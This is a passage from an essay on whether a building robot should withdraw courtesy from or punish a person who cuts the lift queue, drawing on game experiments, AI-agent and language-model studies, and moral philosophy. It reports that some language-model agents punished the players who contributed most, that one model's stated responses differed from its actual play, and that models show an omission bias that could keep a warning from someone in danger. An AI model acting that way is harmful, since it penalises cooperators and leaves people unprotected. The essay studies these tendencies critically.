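| Cooperate | 2 | −2 | −5 |
| Defect | 4 | 0 | −3 |
| Punish | 2 | −2 | −5 |

A player who keeps defecting scores 4 against a cooperator and 0 against someone who defects back. Of the four units lost, three are units the partner no longer gives and one is a unit the partner takes, so defecting back is mostly withdrawal with a small imposed cost. Punishing the defector instead of cooperating lowers the defector's score by seven units, compared with four for defecting back.

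| | Smaller gift | Larger gift |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation without the option to punish | 21.2% | 43.0% |
| Cooperation with it | 52.4% | 59.7% |

Students cooperated more when they had the option to punish, and a great deal more when the gift was small. But the option did not significantly change average earnings, because the losses from punishment offset the gains from the extra cooperation. Students who punished more earned less, and the five highest earners in the smaller-gift version never punished. High earners tended to respond to defection by defecting themselves.

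One of the games shows why punishers did so badly. A player cooperated once, met with defection, and then punished four times in a row while the partner kept defecting. The punisher finished on −10 and the partner on −9. If the punisher had instead defected from the second round on, and the partner had still kept defecting, they would have finished on −2 and 3 respectively.

The slogan in the title still needs qualifying, because the high earners played among people who did punish and may have profited from a threat that others paid to maintain. A designer may also care more about whether Dana stops pushing in than about who ends the year with the most units.

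The control games also show that meeting the deterrence condition does not guarantee cooperation. By that formula, permanent defection in return should deter defection when the continuation probability is at least 0.67 with the smaller gift and 0.5 with the larger. The probability in the games was 0.75, yet most choices were still defections. Above the threshold, cooperation can be in a player's interest, but players also have to believe that their partner will cooperate, and a probability well above the threshold seems to help.

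### Help, pass or hurt

Ule, Schram and colleagues (2009), in *Indirect punishment and generosity towards strangers*, separated the two responses properly. In each of 100 rounds, their 140 participants were paired at random, and one of each pair, the donor, saw what the other had recently done as a donor. The donor could then:

- help, which cost the donor 200 francs of play money and gave the recipient 250;
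- pass, which changed nothing for either of them;
- hurt, which cost the donor 50 francs and took 250 from the recipient.

In a control version, the option to hurt still cost the donor 50 francs but took nothing from the recipient. Passing on someone who had been unhelpful is purely withdrawal.

The threat of punishment did not detectably increase helping. Donors helped 61.2% of the time when they could do real damage and 60.0% when they couldn't, a difference well within chance. They also preferred passing to hurting, which they chose only 3.4% of the time even when it was effective.

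In the control version, withdrawal kept people helping for the length of the experiment, but defection was still the most profitable policy. People who never helped anyone earned the most, about 24 francs a round, while people who helped the helpful earned about 13. Over a longer period, people might have noticed this difference. When hurting was effective, the never-helpers earned about 6 francs and the helpers between 14 and 15. Donors hurt the never-helpers about one time in eight, which is enough to explain nearly all of the drop in their earnings. The comparison is based on a handful of never-helpers in 14 groups, and some of the differences are only marginally significant.

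The amounts also made it hard for withdrawal to deter people from passing. Someone who always passes saves 200 francs each time, and ends up worse off only if they lose help on more than four occasions in five as a result. Judging by their earnings, the never-helpers in the control version still received help about one time in five. Withdrawal alone would more easily protect a courtesy that is worth much more to Dana than the effort of returning it.

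Another problem for a robot that withdraws in public is that onlookers may not know why it did so. In an experiment, donors could pay a small fee to learn whether a recipient had refused to help someone who deserved the refusal. Most of those who rewarded helpfulness judged people by the plain record, which counts any refusal against them. Staff who see the robot go ahead of Dana, without having seen what she did earlier, may likewise conclude that the robot is rude.

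Rockenbach and Milinski combined punishment with a chance to withhold help. Max Planck Society's *When reputation matters, punishment may be reduced to the extreme cases* (2006) describes their experiment, in which groups of eight students played 20 rounds of a public goods game. Before each round, players chose between a group where they could only build a reputation, and so lose support if they behaved badly, and one where they could also punish. About 70% began in the group without punishment, but more and more moved to the group with both options. Contributions there were higher than in any other version of the game. Punishment costs were two-thirds lower than when punishment was the only tool, though players punished free riders harder when they did punish.

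This is the best evidence for withdrawing first and keeping a harsher response in reserve. But players chose their own groups, so some of the success may be due to which players moved, since people who expect to cooperate have less to fear from punishment.

A similar experiment by Rand and others in 2009 let players reward one another after each round, so they could withhold rewards from free riders while still rewarding cooperators. According to *Social Environment Shapes the Speed of Cooperation*, 192 students in fixed groups of four played up to 50 rounds with rewards, punishments, both or neither. Rand and his colleagues concluded that rewards were better than punishments at sustaining cooperation.

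### Retaliation and misdirected punishment

In Fehr and Gächter's experiments, people who had just been punished couldn't strike back in the same round. When Nikiforakis changed the design to let them, much of the benefit of punishment disappeared. Contributions fell steadily, about as fast as with no punishment, whether or not the groups kept the same members.

Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, found a slightly milder result with 336 students in York. Over 15 rounds, players could pay one point to take three from another player, and anyone punished could retaliate at the same price. Contributions no longer declined as they did without punishment, but the overall gain was modest and could have been due to chance. Some decisions were made by teams of three who discussed them in an online chat, so the researchers could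 read their reasons. Teams punished low contributors partly out of anger, and they retaliated because being punished had annoyed them. Players who had punished a low contributor lost about as much to retaliation as players who had punished a good one.

Punishment may work better over longer periods. In a 50-round experiment by Gächter, Renner and Sefton, it raised earnings, since a group that has learned to cooperate rarely needs to use it. But *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) cites later work in which punishment lowered earnings even over long periods once players could retaliate. The case for imposing costs therefore depends a good deal on whether the target can retaliate. Dana could do so by blocking the robot's path with a trolley or unplugging its charger.

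People also punish cooperators. In the York experiment, players who had contributed at least the group average lost 0.36 points a round to punishment, compared with 1.8 for those who had contributed less. Fehr and Gächter also saw some of this and suggested several explanations, including error, a wish to come out ahead of the others, and revenge on whoever had probably punished the player before. In one game that Dreber and colleagues describe, a player punished a partner who had always cooperated, after which cooperation ended. A robot can punish the wrong person by mistaking one person for another, even if it shouldn't feel spite, and someone wrongly punished has even more reason to retaliate.

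People can also resent losing a favour, but withdrawal gives them less to avenge and doesn't require the robot to find a harm to inflict. It may be worth trying something milder first, such as a polite sentence at the lift doors, which would be easy to test. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017), in *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, found that a simple message appealing to players' goodwill could keep cooperation high over many rounds without any punishment.

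### Stronger partners and partners who can leave

The robot may be more powerful than Dana in some ways, for example if it can call the lift from any floor. A strong punisher might do better because its target wouldn't dare to retaliate. Bone and colleagues tested this idea with 120 participants, who played 50-round games in pairs. Players could pay one unit to punish their partner, who lost four units if the punisher was strong and one if the punisher was weak. Players could also sit out a round.

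The prediction was wrong. Nobody retaliated against a weak partner. When a strong partner punished a defection and then cooperated, both weak and strong players retaliated in more than a fifth of cases, although there were only about a hundred such opportunities in all. Punishment also didn't reliably get defectors to cooperate again. In games between two strong players, 71% of those who had defected against a cooperator cooperated in the next round if their partner let the defection pass, but only 22% did if their partner punished them. The researchers suggest that a punishment that takes little from the punisher and a lot from the target can look like an attempt to get ahead.

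Strength did have some value as a background threat, since both weak and strong players cooperated more with strong partners. But when strong players faced weak ones, the strong players punished cooperation 9% of the time and the weak players 4%.

The results for withdrawal are not encouraging. Players who had just defected cooperated in the next round 48% of the time if their partner had cooperated, and 10% of the time if their partner had also defected. Sitting out a round is closer to pure withdrawal than defecting back is, and it seemed to make a defecting partner less likely to return to cooperation. Players chose whom to punish and when to sit out, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the response. Pairs stuck in mutual defection differ from pairs with one lapse, and people may save their harshest responses for partners who have already defected several times. Still, a partner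 can easily misread a silent absence, which is another reason for the robot to announce that it is withdrawing.

The weaker players sat out most often, in 19% of rounds against a strong partner, and players of both kinds were more likely to sit out after a punishment. So a robot that holds the lift might only make Dana take the stairs, which would clear the queue without making her cooperate.

In theory, being able to leave can also make cooperation easier to establish. Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, simulated a population of 100 in which random groups of five could join a shared project or live on a small safe income. Some of those who joined contributed, some free rode, and some, the punishers, contributed and also paid to fine the free riders. Individuals tended to copy whoever was doing well. Free riders took over almost completely when joining was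 compulsory, but when it was voluntary, the population consisted of punishers about 72% of the time.

Leaving works here because it stops free riders from taking over permanently. Once free riders are common, the project returns less than staying out, so people leave. The few who still join form small groups in which cooperation is profitable, and punishers can spread because they have few free riders to fine. Without any punishers, the population cycled endlessly between cooperating, free riding and staying out. Fining those who stayed out made things worse, reducing the punishers' share of the time to 40%. These results come from simulated agents that imitate others, not from people, but the last one is a reason not to let the robot penalise staff who would rather avoid it.

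### Litterers and everyday offenders

Students in a laboratory know they are being watched, and many of these games give them a way to punish other players. For *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016) ran their experiment at the two main railway stations in Cologne instead. An actress dropped either a coffee cup or a large bag of rubbish on the platform near a passenger standing alone. In half of the trials, she then pretended to drop some books by accident, to see whether the passenger would help her.

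In an earlier experiment at the same place, 42.9% of passengers had helped her when she hadn't littered. Only 13% helped after she littered with the cup, and 12% after she littered with the bag, so about three passengers in ten seem to have withheld help because of the littering. Fewer confronted her, 20% when she dropped no books and 9% when she did. This difference suggests that some people withheld help instead of reprimanding her when they had the chance.

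Neither response grew with the offence, although people surveyed at the stations thought the bag was worse. Among those who said littering would bother them but they wouldn't confront the litterer, 60% gave fear of retaliation as the reason, and more of them did so for the bag than for the cup. Nobody mentioned that fear as a reason for helping. Most people seemed to have a fixed view on whether to help litterers, whatever the amount of litter. A designer who wants the robot to withdraw more from worse offenders can't assume that people do this instinctively.

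Because the litterer was an actress, the experiment can't show whether losing help would have changed her behaviour. A real litterer might not have connected the lack of help with her littering, since many passengers don't help with dropped books even when nobody has littered.

In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) asked 257 Dutch adults over two weeks about bad behaviour they had come across. Participants gossiped about the offender in 44% of cases, confronted the offender in 35% and avoided the offender in 35%. They were more likely to confront the offender when they had been the victim, valued the offender or had more power. They were more likely to gossip about or avoid the offender when they had less power or thought the offence was worse. These are self-reports, and people may avoid an offender just to protect themselves.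 But withdrawal is clearly an ordinary human response, and Dana has probably experienced it before.

### A machine as the other player

In all these experiments, people were responding to other people. The findings that apply most easily to the robot concern how much a response takes from a defector, how much it requires to carry out, and who else it affects. People's emotions are harder to predict. They may be less angry with a machine than with a colleague, or they may resent being disciplined by something they regard as equipment. The Americans who felt little guilt about exploiting an AI in the trust game might not accept that they had done anything to deserve a response.

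Punishment by a robot would probably be less safe than these experiments suggest. Human punishers often hold back because they are afraid, tired or unwilling to pay, and in the experiment by Ule and colleagues they hurt even persistent defectors only about one time in eight. A robot following a rule would have no such reluctance. It could punish every defection it detects, which is far more punishment than most of these experiments measured, and it would repeat its mistakes just as consistently. Consistency could also make withdrawal work better, since Dana would know exactly which courtesy she had lost and how to get it back.

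The robot's power over the lift also affects what its operator hears. Molho and colleagues found that people with less power tend to gossip about others and avoid them instead of confronting them. If staff feel they have less power than the robot, those it has treated unfairly may grumble to one another and take the stairs, and an operator who counts complaints could conclude that the rule is working well.

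## How artificial agents respond to defectors

A robot will respond to Dana consistently only if it can recognise a defection and then follow its rule. Almost a decade ago, engineers built learning agents that could do both in simple games. The language models that now run many agents are harder to predict. Some keep cooperating with a partner who exploits them, and others have punished the players who contributed most.

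### Measuring the gain and taking it back

In the prisoner's dilemma every move carries a label, so an agent can simply copy its partner's last one. Moves at the lift have no labels. Dana walks, waits and steers a trolley, and the robot has to work out which of these movements amount to defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, got round the problem by measuring what the partner gains. Their agent works like this:

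1. Before it meets a partner, it practises against a copy of itself under two scoring rules. When each copy earns only its own points, the result is a selfish policy. When each earns the sum of both players' points, the result is a cooperative policy.
2. It starts the real game with the cooperative policy. At every step it compares the partner's move with the one the cooperative policy would have made in the partner's place.
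3. If the moves differ, it simulates the next part of the game many times. Half the simulations begin with the partner's actual move and half with the cooperative one, and all of them continue cooperatively. The difference in the partner's average score is what the partner gained.
4. It keeps a running total of these gains. Once the total passes a threshold, T, it runs more simulations to find how many turns of the selfish policy would take more than α times that total from the partner, where α is greater than 1.
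5. It plays the selfish policy for that many turns, then cooperates again, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

Suppose Dana gains 3 minutes by pushing in, and α is 1.5. The robot must take back more than 4.5 minutes. If she loses 3 minutes on each day that it doesn't yield, it stops yielding for two days. A higher T would stop the robot from reacting to errors in its estimates, but would also let Dana keep more small gains. Raising α would deter her more strongly, but would also do more harm to anyone the robot wrongly treats as a defector.

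Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the agent in a game called Coins, where two players, each with their own colour, move around a small grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but loses 2 points whenever the other player picks up a coin of the first player's colour.

| Agent | Average score against a copy of itself | What a partner gains by always cooperating instead of playing selfishly |
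|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | −41 |
| Always plays selfishly | 2 | −58 |
| Measures the gain and takes it back | 63 | 33 |
| Turns selfish for good after any unexpected move | 2 | −59 |

The last row shows why the agent measures gains instead of watching for particular moves. There are often several equally cooperative ways to cross a grid, and an agent that treats every unfamiliar one as a betrayal soon stops cooperating with anybody. A robot that expected Dana to queue in one way would also stop cooperating with her if she queued in another.

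The agent also taught others to cooperate. Learning agents that Lerer and Peysakhovich paired with it learned to leave its coins alone, whereas those paired with an unconditional cooperator learned to take every coin.

The uncooperative policy harms the other player, who loses 2 points for every coin it steals. In the second game, a version of Pong, scoring a point also takes 2 from the opponent. The policy is a case of indifference, since training gave the other player's score no weight, as a caring coefficient of zero would. But the agent switches to it because the partner defected, and keeps using it until the partner has lost enough, so the response as a whole is an imposed cost.

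In Coins, the agent has no milder response. It cooperates by leaving the other player's coins alone, so it can stop cooperating only by taking them. Other settings offer more options. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that between trading partners, the uncooperative policy can simply be to stop dealing. A designer could likewise give the robot a policy that stops yielding but still goes round the bays, and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Lerer and Peysakhovich's proof that cooperation is a partner's best reply would still require the partner to lose more from a permanent end to cooperation than it could gain from any single defection.

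The robot would also have to simulate a building full of people, which is much harder than simulating a grid of coins, so its estimate of what Dana gained could be badly wrong.

### A separate act for punishing

Some researchers give their agents an action whose only direct effect is to hurt another player. In a 2017 model of a shared resource by Perolat, Leibo and others, agents gathered apples that grew back only while other apples remained nearby. Each agent could fire a beam that briefly removed any agent it hit from the game. The agents learned to use the beam to keep rivals away from the apples. Excluding rivals could give the apples time to recover, but it also made harvests unequal.

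Those agents had no rule linking the beam to greed, so they learned to use it in whatever way increased their reward. A robot that learned from its delivery times might likewise learn to keep the lift from people who had always taken turns. The agent in Coins can't learn to harm cooperators this way, because it switches to its harmful policy only after measuring that the other player has gained by defecting. Tang and colleagues use scaled penalties to try to link a separate punishing act to greed in the same way.

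### Language models facing free riders

Designers usually steer a language model with written instructions, but the model also has habits from its training, and one of them is to keep being nice. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, had five small open models play 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against programmed partners, some generous and some extortionate. They compared how often a model cooperated right after its partner exploited it with how often it cooperated after mutual cooperation.

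Three of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Their cooperation fell by an average of 49 percentage points after they were exploited. In the other two, trained mainly to follow instructions, it rose by 7 points. One of these, Llama 3.1 8B, cooperated 28 points more often after being exploited, roughly the opposite of what would deter exploitation.

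Jung and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, one of the reasoning models, a short reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total. The reminder widened the gap between its cooperation with generous partners and with extortionate ones from 53 points to 80. Most of the change came from steadier cooperation with generous partners. The model was already quick to stop cooperating with extortionate ones.

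Other experiments let models pay to punish. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every copy chose between a group that let members reward and punish one another and one that didn't. One token bought either a reward of 1 or a penalty of 3. In the human experiment they used for comparison, people punished 1.66 times for every reward. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 punished about once for every 20 rewards, and GPT-4o practically never. The highest ratio for any model was 0.88 punishments per reward, from o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting.

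None of those three models produced any free riders, so they had little to punish. Their reliance on rewards is therefore weak evidence that they would rather respond to a free rider by withholding rewards than by punishing. OpenAI's o1-preview is a better test, because it contributed a quarter of its tokens or less about half the time. It punished only 8 times for every 100 rewards, but this is hard to interpret because it also chose the group without sanctions about half the time, and nobody could punish it there.

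In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had groups of four agents play ten rounds with 20 tokens each. In one version, agents could punish another member by paying 1 token to take 3 from them. All the agents ran on Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models. The option to punish lowered final-round contributions at every model size, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, whereas it raised them by about 12 tokens in comparable experiments with people.

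| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Change | Who received more punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | Almost no difference |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | High contributors |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | No difference |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | High contributors |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | High contributors |
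| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | Low contributors |

People who punish cooperators are often taking revenge, but the models weren't. The punishment an agent received in one round had almost no bearing on what it handed out in the next, and two of the three model sizes that singled out high contributors did so in the first round, before there was anything to avenge. Misdirected punishment can't fully explain why contributions fell, because the 3-billion-parameter model had the largest drop and showed no preference about whom to punish, while the 32-billion-parameter model picked the right targets and still contributed slightly less. Teo attributes the drop to the cost of sanctions. Calling the sanctions "fees" or "deductions" instead of punishment made no consistent difference.

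Teo treats the choice of targets as provisional because it changed with model size and prompt wording. Also, when the software couldn't parse an answer, it recorded zero punishment, so the true amount may be higher.

More important for the robot, Teo also found that the 32-billion model's answer to a single question didn't match its behavior over ten actual rounds. When asked what it would contribute if the others gave a stated amount, it adjusted its answer about as much as people do. But in the actual rounds without punishment, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round as they learned about one another, while the models' stayed flat or rose on average. So a model may give the right answer when an engineer asks how it would treat a defector, yet not act that way over a week of mornings at the lift.

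### Arrangements that keep models cooperating

More recent models do respond to incentives, according to Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. They told every model to maximise its own points. When a game was played only once, all of them except GPT-4o nearly always defected. The researchers then added one of several arrangements:

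- Repetition: the same players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round, and see what happened in the last three.
- Reputation: partners change every round, but each player sees the other's recent record. In a fuller version, players also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- Mediation: players can let a mediator move for them, and the mediator's choice depends on who else has done so.
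- Contracts: players agree in advance on payments between them that depend on what each one does.

The scores below run from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The second column shows the scores after a simulation in which users kept switching to whichever models were earning the most.

| Arrangement | Average score | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
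| Reputation | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The result for repetition gives some support to withdrawal. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating means giving up 1 point so that the other player gains 2, and defecting takes nothing from anyone. Defecting in return is therefore pure withdrawal, and the models did better in this game than in the other three. But every player was a model calculating its own advantage. Dana may not think that way, and a considerate robot isn't supposed to maximise only its own points.

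Reputation worked much less well, which is a problem for sharing courier records between buildings. In the reputation games, models cooperated less with a player who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record. A courier with a good record could therefore receive less courtesy than a stranger. Giving players a fuller record brought no improvement, though it should have helped them tell a justified refusal from a selfish one. The difference between the two versions is small enough to be chance.

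Contracts did best. They are closer to imposing costs than to withdrawing consideration, because a contract can make a defector pay. But the players agree to the payment beforehand, and the money goes to the other player. The robot can't negotiate with Dana at the lift doors, but the building could ask staff to agree to a rule. A booking system for the lift would be a kind of mediator, since it could give turns to everyone who used it and leave everyone else to compete for the remaining turns.

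Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any single pairing. Newer models have since surpassed all six, and these generations differ enough that a designer should repeat the test on whichever model will run the robot.

### A preference for doing nothing

Withdrawal often means not acting, and language models seem to favour inaction. Psychologists call the tendency to judge harm from an action more harshly than equal harm from inaction omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found a stronger omission bias in language models than in people, using 13 pairs of moral dilemmas. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, with 218 pairs, in *OMIT the Action*.

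Each pair describes the same choice with the default reversed. For example, you have hit a deer with your car, and it lies suffering on the road. In one version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for your word, and you are asked whether you will tell the friend to go ahead. In the other, the friend is about to kill the deer, and you are asked whether you will intervene. Anyone with a settled view of what should happen to the deer will answer yes to one question and no to the other. A model that answers no to both lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, so it is choosing inaction whatever the outcome.

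| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

Within each family, the larger model was less biased. Lee and colleagues also tested five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which chose inaction both times in 18% of pairs, and Grok 4.3, which did so in 12%.

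These rates are higher than they would be on an ordinary set of dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues kept only the pairs on which a panel of five simulated philosophers disagreed. The eight models averaged 30% on those pairs, compared with 17% on a random sample of all usable pairs. Answering "no" also always means not acting, so a model that merely tends to say no would look biased against acting.

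Instructions changed the results substantially, sometimes for the worse. When the eight models reasoned step by step before answering, the average rate of double inaction fell from 30% to 14%, but double action rose from 6% to 14%. When they had to give a tentative answer and then imagine the situation with the default reversed, double inaction rose to 57%. Lee and colleagues suspect that a model that commits early to inaction uses the rest of its reasoning to justify that choice.

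Suppose a language model runs the robot, which has been fetching Dana's parcels early as a favour. After she pushes in, the model can stop fetching them or hold the lift on another floor. A model with omission bias will tend to stop fetching, because that requires no action. Its designer may conclude that the model understands which response is milder. Now suppose the building's software sends Dana's parcels up early unless the model cancels the order. The same model will tend not to cancel it, however often she pushes in. Whether she loses the favour then depends on how somebody set up the software and has little to do with what would deter her.

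The bias is more dangerous when someone is about to get hurt. If Dana is walking towards an open pit, warning her requires an action, which the bias discourages. A rule that lets the robot withdraw protection gives the model a second reason to keep quiet, and neither reason depends on how far she would fall. Ending a withdrawal can also require an action, so a two-day withdrawal might last until somebody complains. In a chatbot, the bias could instead discourage withdrawal, because the model has to act to end a conversation with an abusive user.

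How often this would happen in practice is uncertain. The OMIT dilemmas are deliberately ambiguous, and a model that hesitates over an injured deer may still shout a warning to someone approaching a pit. On the pairs that the panel left out, double inaction averaged only 12%. But a designer can reduce the danger without knowing the exact rate by sending warnings by default and making every withdrawal expire automatically. If the model then fails to act, Dana keeps a courtesy she hasn't earned, which is much less harmful than a fall.

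## What a person's defection can justify

Withdrawing the robot's courtesy won't deter Dana if that courtesy saves her only half a minute a day and she leaves the company in five days. Holding the lift on another floor might stop her, but that doesn't settle whether the robot may do it.

The answer depends on which claims Dana lost by defecting. Before that, she had a claim to reciprocal favours, such as turns at the lift. Most people would say she also had a claim to be rescued, at least when that takes only an effortless warning, and a claim not to be harmed. She could lose her claim to favours and keep the other two.

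### Fair play

The usual argument that a defector loses the first claim comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. He wrote in 1955 that when people restrict their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. John Rawls developed this in 1964 into a duty of fair play. If a scheme is just and benefits everyone, and works only because nearly everyone cooperates, a person who has accepted its benefits must do her part.

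The lift example fits the argument well because Dana's colleagues give something up by waiting, and she gets upstairs sooner as a result. The right belongs to them and to the people expecting parcels, so the argument doesn't require the robot to have rights.

Simmons, in *Justification and Legitimacy*, doubts some of Rawls's conditions. Imagine a town that bans watering lawns in the evening to protect the water pressure, although the pressure would hold even if half the residents ignored the ban. Someone who waters anyway still takes advantage of the others. Dana likewise acts unfairly even when she pushes in on a quiet morning and barely delays anyone. Simmons also suggests that people owe a share of the burdens proportional to the benefits the scheme allows them. If the robot's sensors often miss a colleague in a wheelchair, so that it rarely yields to him, he owes it fewer turns than Dana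 does.

Accepting a benefit also differs from merely receiving one. Simmons imagines a mad doctor who kidnaps him and injects a drug that makes him stronger and cleverer. He benefits without having accepted anything. Dana plainly accepts the robot's turn when she takes it. She didn't ask for the warnings, so she may not have accepted them, and even if she has, the fair return would be to warn other people about hazards.

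Fair play therefore supports ending the courtesy. It may support slightly more, because Hart thought it could justify interfering with someone's freedom. Pomona College's *Hart on Natural Rights* interprets him as justifying such interference because it makes people's freedom equal again. On that reading, a building manager could stop Dana at the doors until the people ahead of her had gone up, but could not justify holding an empty lift on another floor, because that gives nobody back their turn.

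The argument doesn't affect the other two claims either. Even a visitor who has never used the lift has a claim to be warned about an open pit and not to be run over. These claims don't depend on taking turns, so Dana doesn't lose them just by refusing to.

### Forfeiture

Anyone who wants the robot to impose costs needs an argument that a defector can lose the claim not to be harmed. Christopher Heath Wellman's forfeiture theory of punishment, which he defended in a 2012 article and a 2017 book, is one such argument. According to Freedom Center's *Visiting Fellow Spotlight Kit Wellman*, the theory permits punishment only if the wrongdoer has forfeited her rights against it by culpably violating other people's rights, or trying to. According to the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wellman thinks neither deterrence nor any other purpose is enough to make punishment acceptable.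 If it were, a court could jail an innocent man whenever everybody believed he was guilty.

Hart's argument gives Wellman the violated right he needs, so Dana may well have forfeited something, though it is much less clear how much. She took three minutes from other people, so she might lose her claim to three minutes of her own, but it would be odd if she also lost her claim to unbroken boxes. The theory has to specify which rights a wrongdoer loses, for how long, and who may then act. Bell and Wellman, in *Rights Forfeiture theory*, distinguish weaker and stronger versions and discuss several such puzzles. Philosophers have written less about how a wrongdoer regains a forfeited right, which matters a good deal to someone who will meet the robot again tomorrow.

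A machine also can't easily tell whether someone acted "culpably." If Dana was rushing medicine upstairs, or couldn't see the robot over her boxes, she has forfeited nothing, but a camera above the doors would record the same movements as if she were at fault.

Rosebury, in *Offenders' Forfeited Right*, thinks forfeiture theory adds little except "rhetorical dignity" to older justifications. It conveys that an offender can't reasonably complain about being treated as she has treated others, but that doesn't justify anyone in punishing her. A designer could accept this and use deterrence as the reason to punish, with forfeiture only removing an obstacle.

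*The Unilateral Authority Theory of Punishment* argues from reciprocity. If a wrongdoer disregards her victim's authority, the victim no longer has to respect hers, and so doesn't have to negotiate with her over how they interact. At the lift, this might let the people Dana pushed past decide when she rides. The robot would gain no authority of its own and would have only what those people or the owner had given it.

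### Defence and threats

McMahan treats self-defence as a matter of liability. Someone responsible for an unjust threat can become liable to harm that averts it, and then the harm doesn't wrong her. Liability gives nobody a reason to harm her when the harm would prevent nothing, so it differs from deserving to suffer. The harm must also be necessary, meaning that no milder response would avert the threat, and proportionate to what it prevents.

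Within these limits, the robot can stay where it is in the doorway while Dana is pushing in. Holding the lift the next morning is harder to defend, since it can't prevent the previous day's wrong and works only by changing what she does later. Even if withdrawal has failed, the owner would have to show that having the manager speak to her or setting up a booking system would fail too. Letting her fall into a pit could never be proportionate, because only a few minutes are at stake.

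Quinn argued in *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish* (1985) that punishment is fundamentally a practice of threats that people make to protect themselves. If they may create a real threat against those who would violate their rights, they may also carry it out. Quinn imagined machines that would detect wrongs and punish them automatically. People would switch on such a machine to protect themselves, and anyone could avoid punishment by not violating their rights. A robot with a fixed rule is fairly similar to that machine, so its owner should ask whether the rule was justified when it took effect, given that the robot would follow it.

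Whether a prior threat helps to justify punishment is controversial. The philosopher Farrell, in *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, writes that it is "not at all obvious" how warning someone of a harm helps to justify inflicting it when she ignores the warning. Posting a sign that the robot crushes queue-jumpers' boxes would give Dana fair notice, but crushing hers would still be wrong. Farrell goes on to defend deterrent violence by appeal to prior threats, but treats the link between threat and justification as needing an argument.

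In *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, Finkelstein considers a harder case, in which a police officer threatens to shoot a suspect if he runs. Killing a man whom the law presumes innocent to stop him fleeing is excessive. Yet Finkelstein finds the threat legitimate, and thinks that following through seems acceptable in at least some cases. The US Supreme Court allows such shootings only when the officer has probable cause to believe that the suspect is a danger to others. Some readers will conclude that the threat was never legitimate. People readily approve of severe threats because they expect them to work. But a robot that never bluffs will carry out its threat every time its sensors detect a defection, including when the sensors are wrong.

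### Making an example of someone

Suppose Dana pushes in on her last day, and the robot holds the lift so that the people watching will learn from it. She has no later chance to behave better, so her lost minutes serve only to influence others. Many philosophers object to harming one person to deter others because it uses that person as a means.

Quinn shared the objection. Otsuka (1996), in *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means*, explains that Quinn denied that a right of self-protection could justify punishing an aggressor solely because doing so deters other people. Otsuka disagrees and uses that same right to justify such punishment. Victor Tadros gives a different reply, that wrongdoers have duties which punishment can enforce. If Dana has a duty to the people she delayed, making her help prevent the next delay only enforces that duty. But *Innocence Lost* argues that in extreme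 circumstances Tadros's view doesn't distinguish the permissible punishment of the guilty from that of the innocent, and proposes repairing it with a theory of forfeiture.

Withdrawal can face this objection too. A robot that refuses to yield to Dana because others are watching also uses her loss to influence them. But the extra turn was never hers, so the robot uses nothing that belongs to her. This is a good defence when the robot stops extending a courtesy, but it is much weaker when the robot stops giving a warning.

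### If the losses are equal

If refusing to yield and holding the lift would each delay Dana by five minutes and deter her equally well, a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, will see no reason to permit one and forbid the other.

Two cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy count against treating acts as morally equal just because they cause equal losses. In Kamm's case, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and a bystander could turn it towards five others, but clearly must not. Scott Hill adds a third man to Rachels's pair, one of whom drowns his young cousin while the other lets his cousin drown. The third man finds the boy already drowning and kills him. Hill thinks he behaves worse than either of the others, because he could have merely let the boy die and chose to kill him. A robot that holds the lift when it could just stop yielding makes the same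 sort of choice, with minutes at stake instead of a life.

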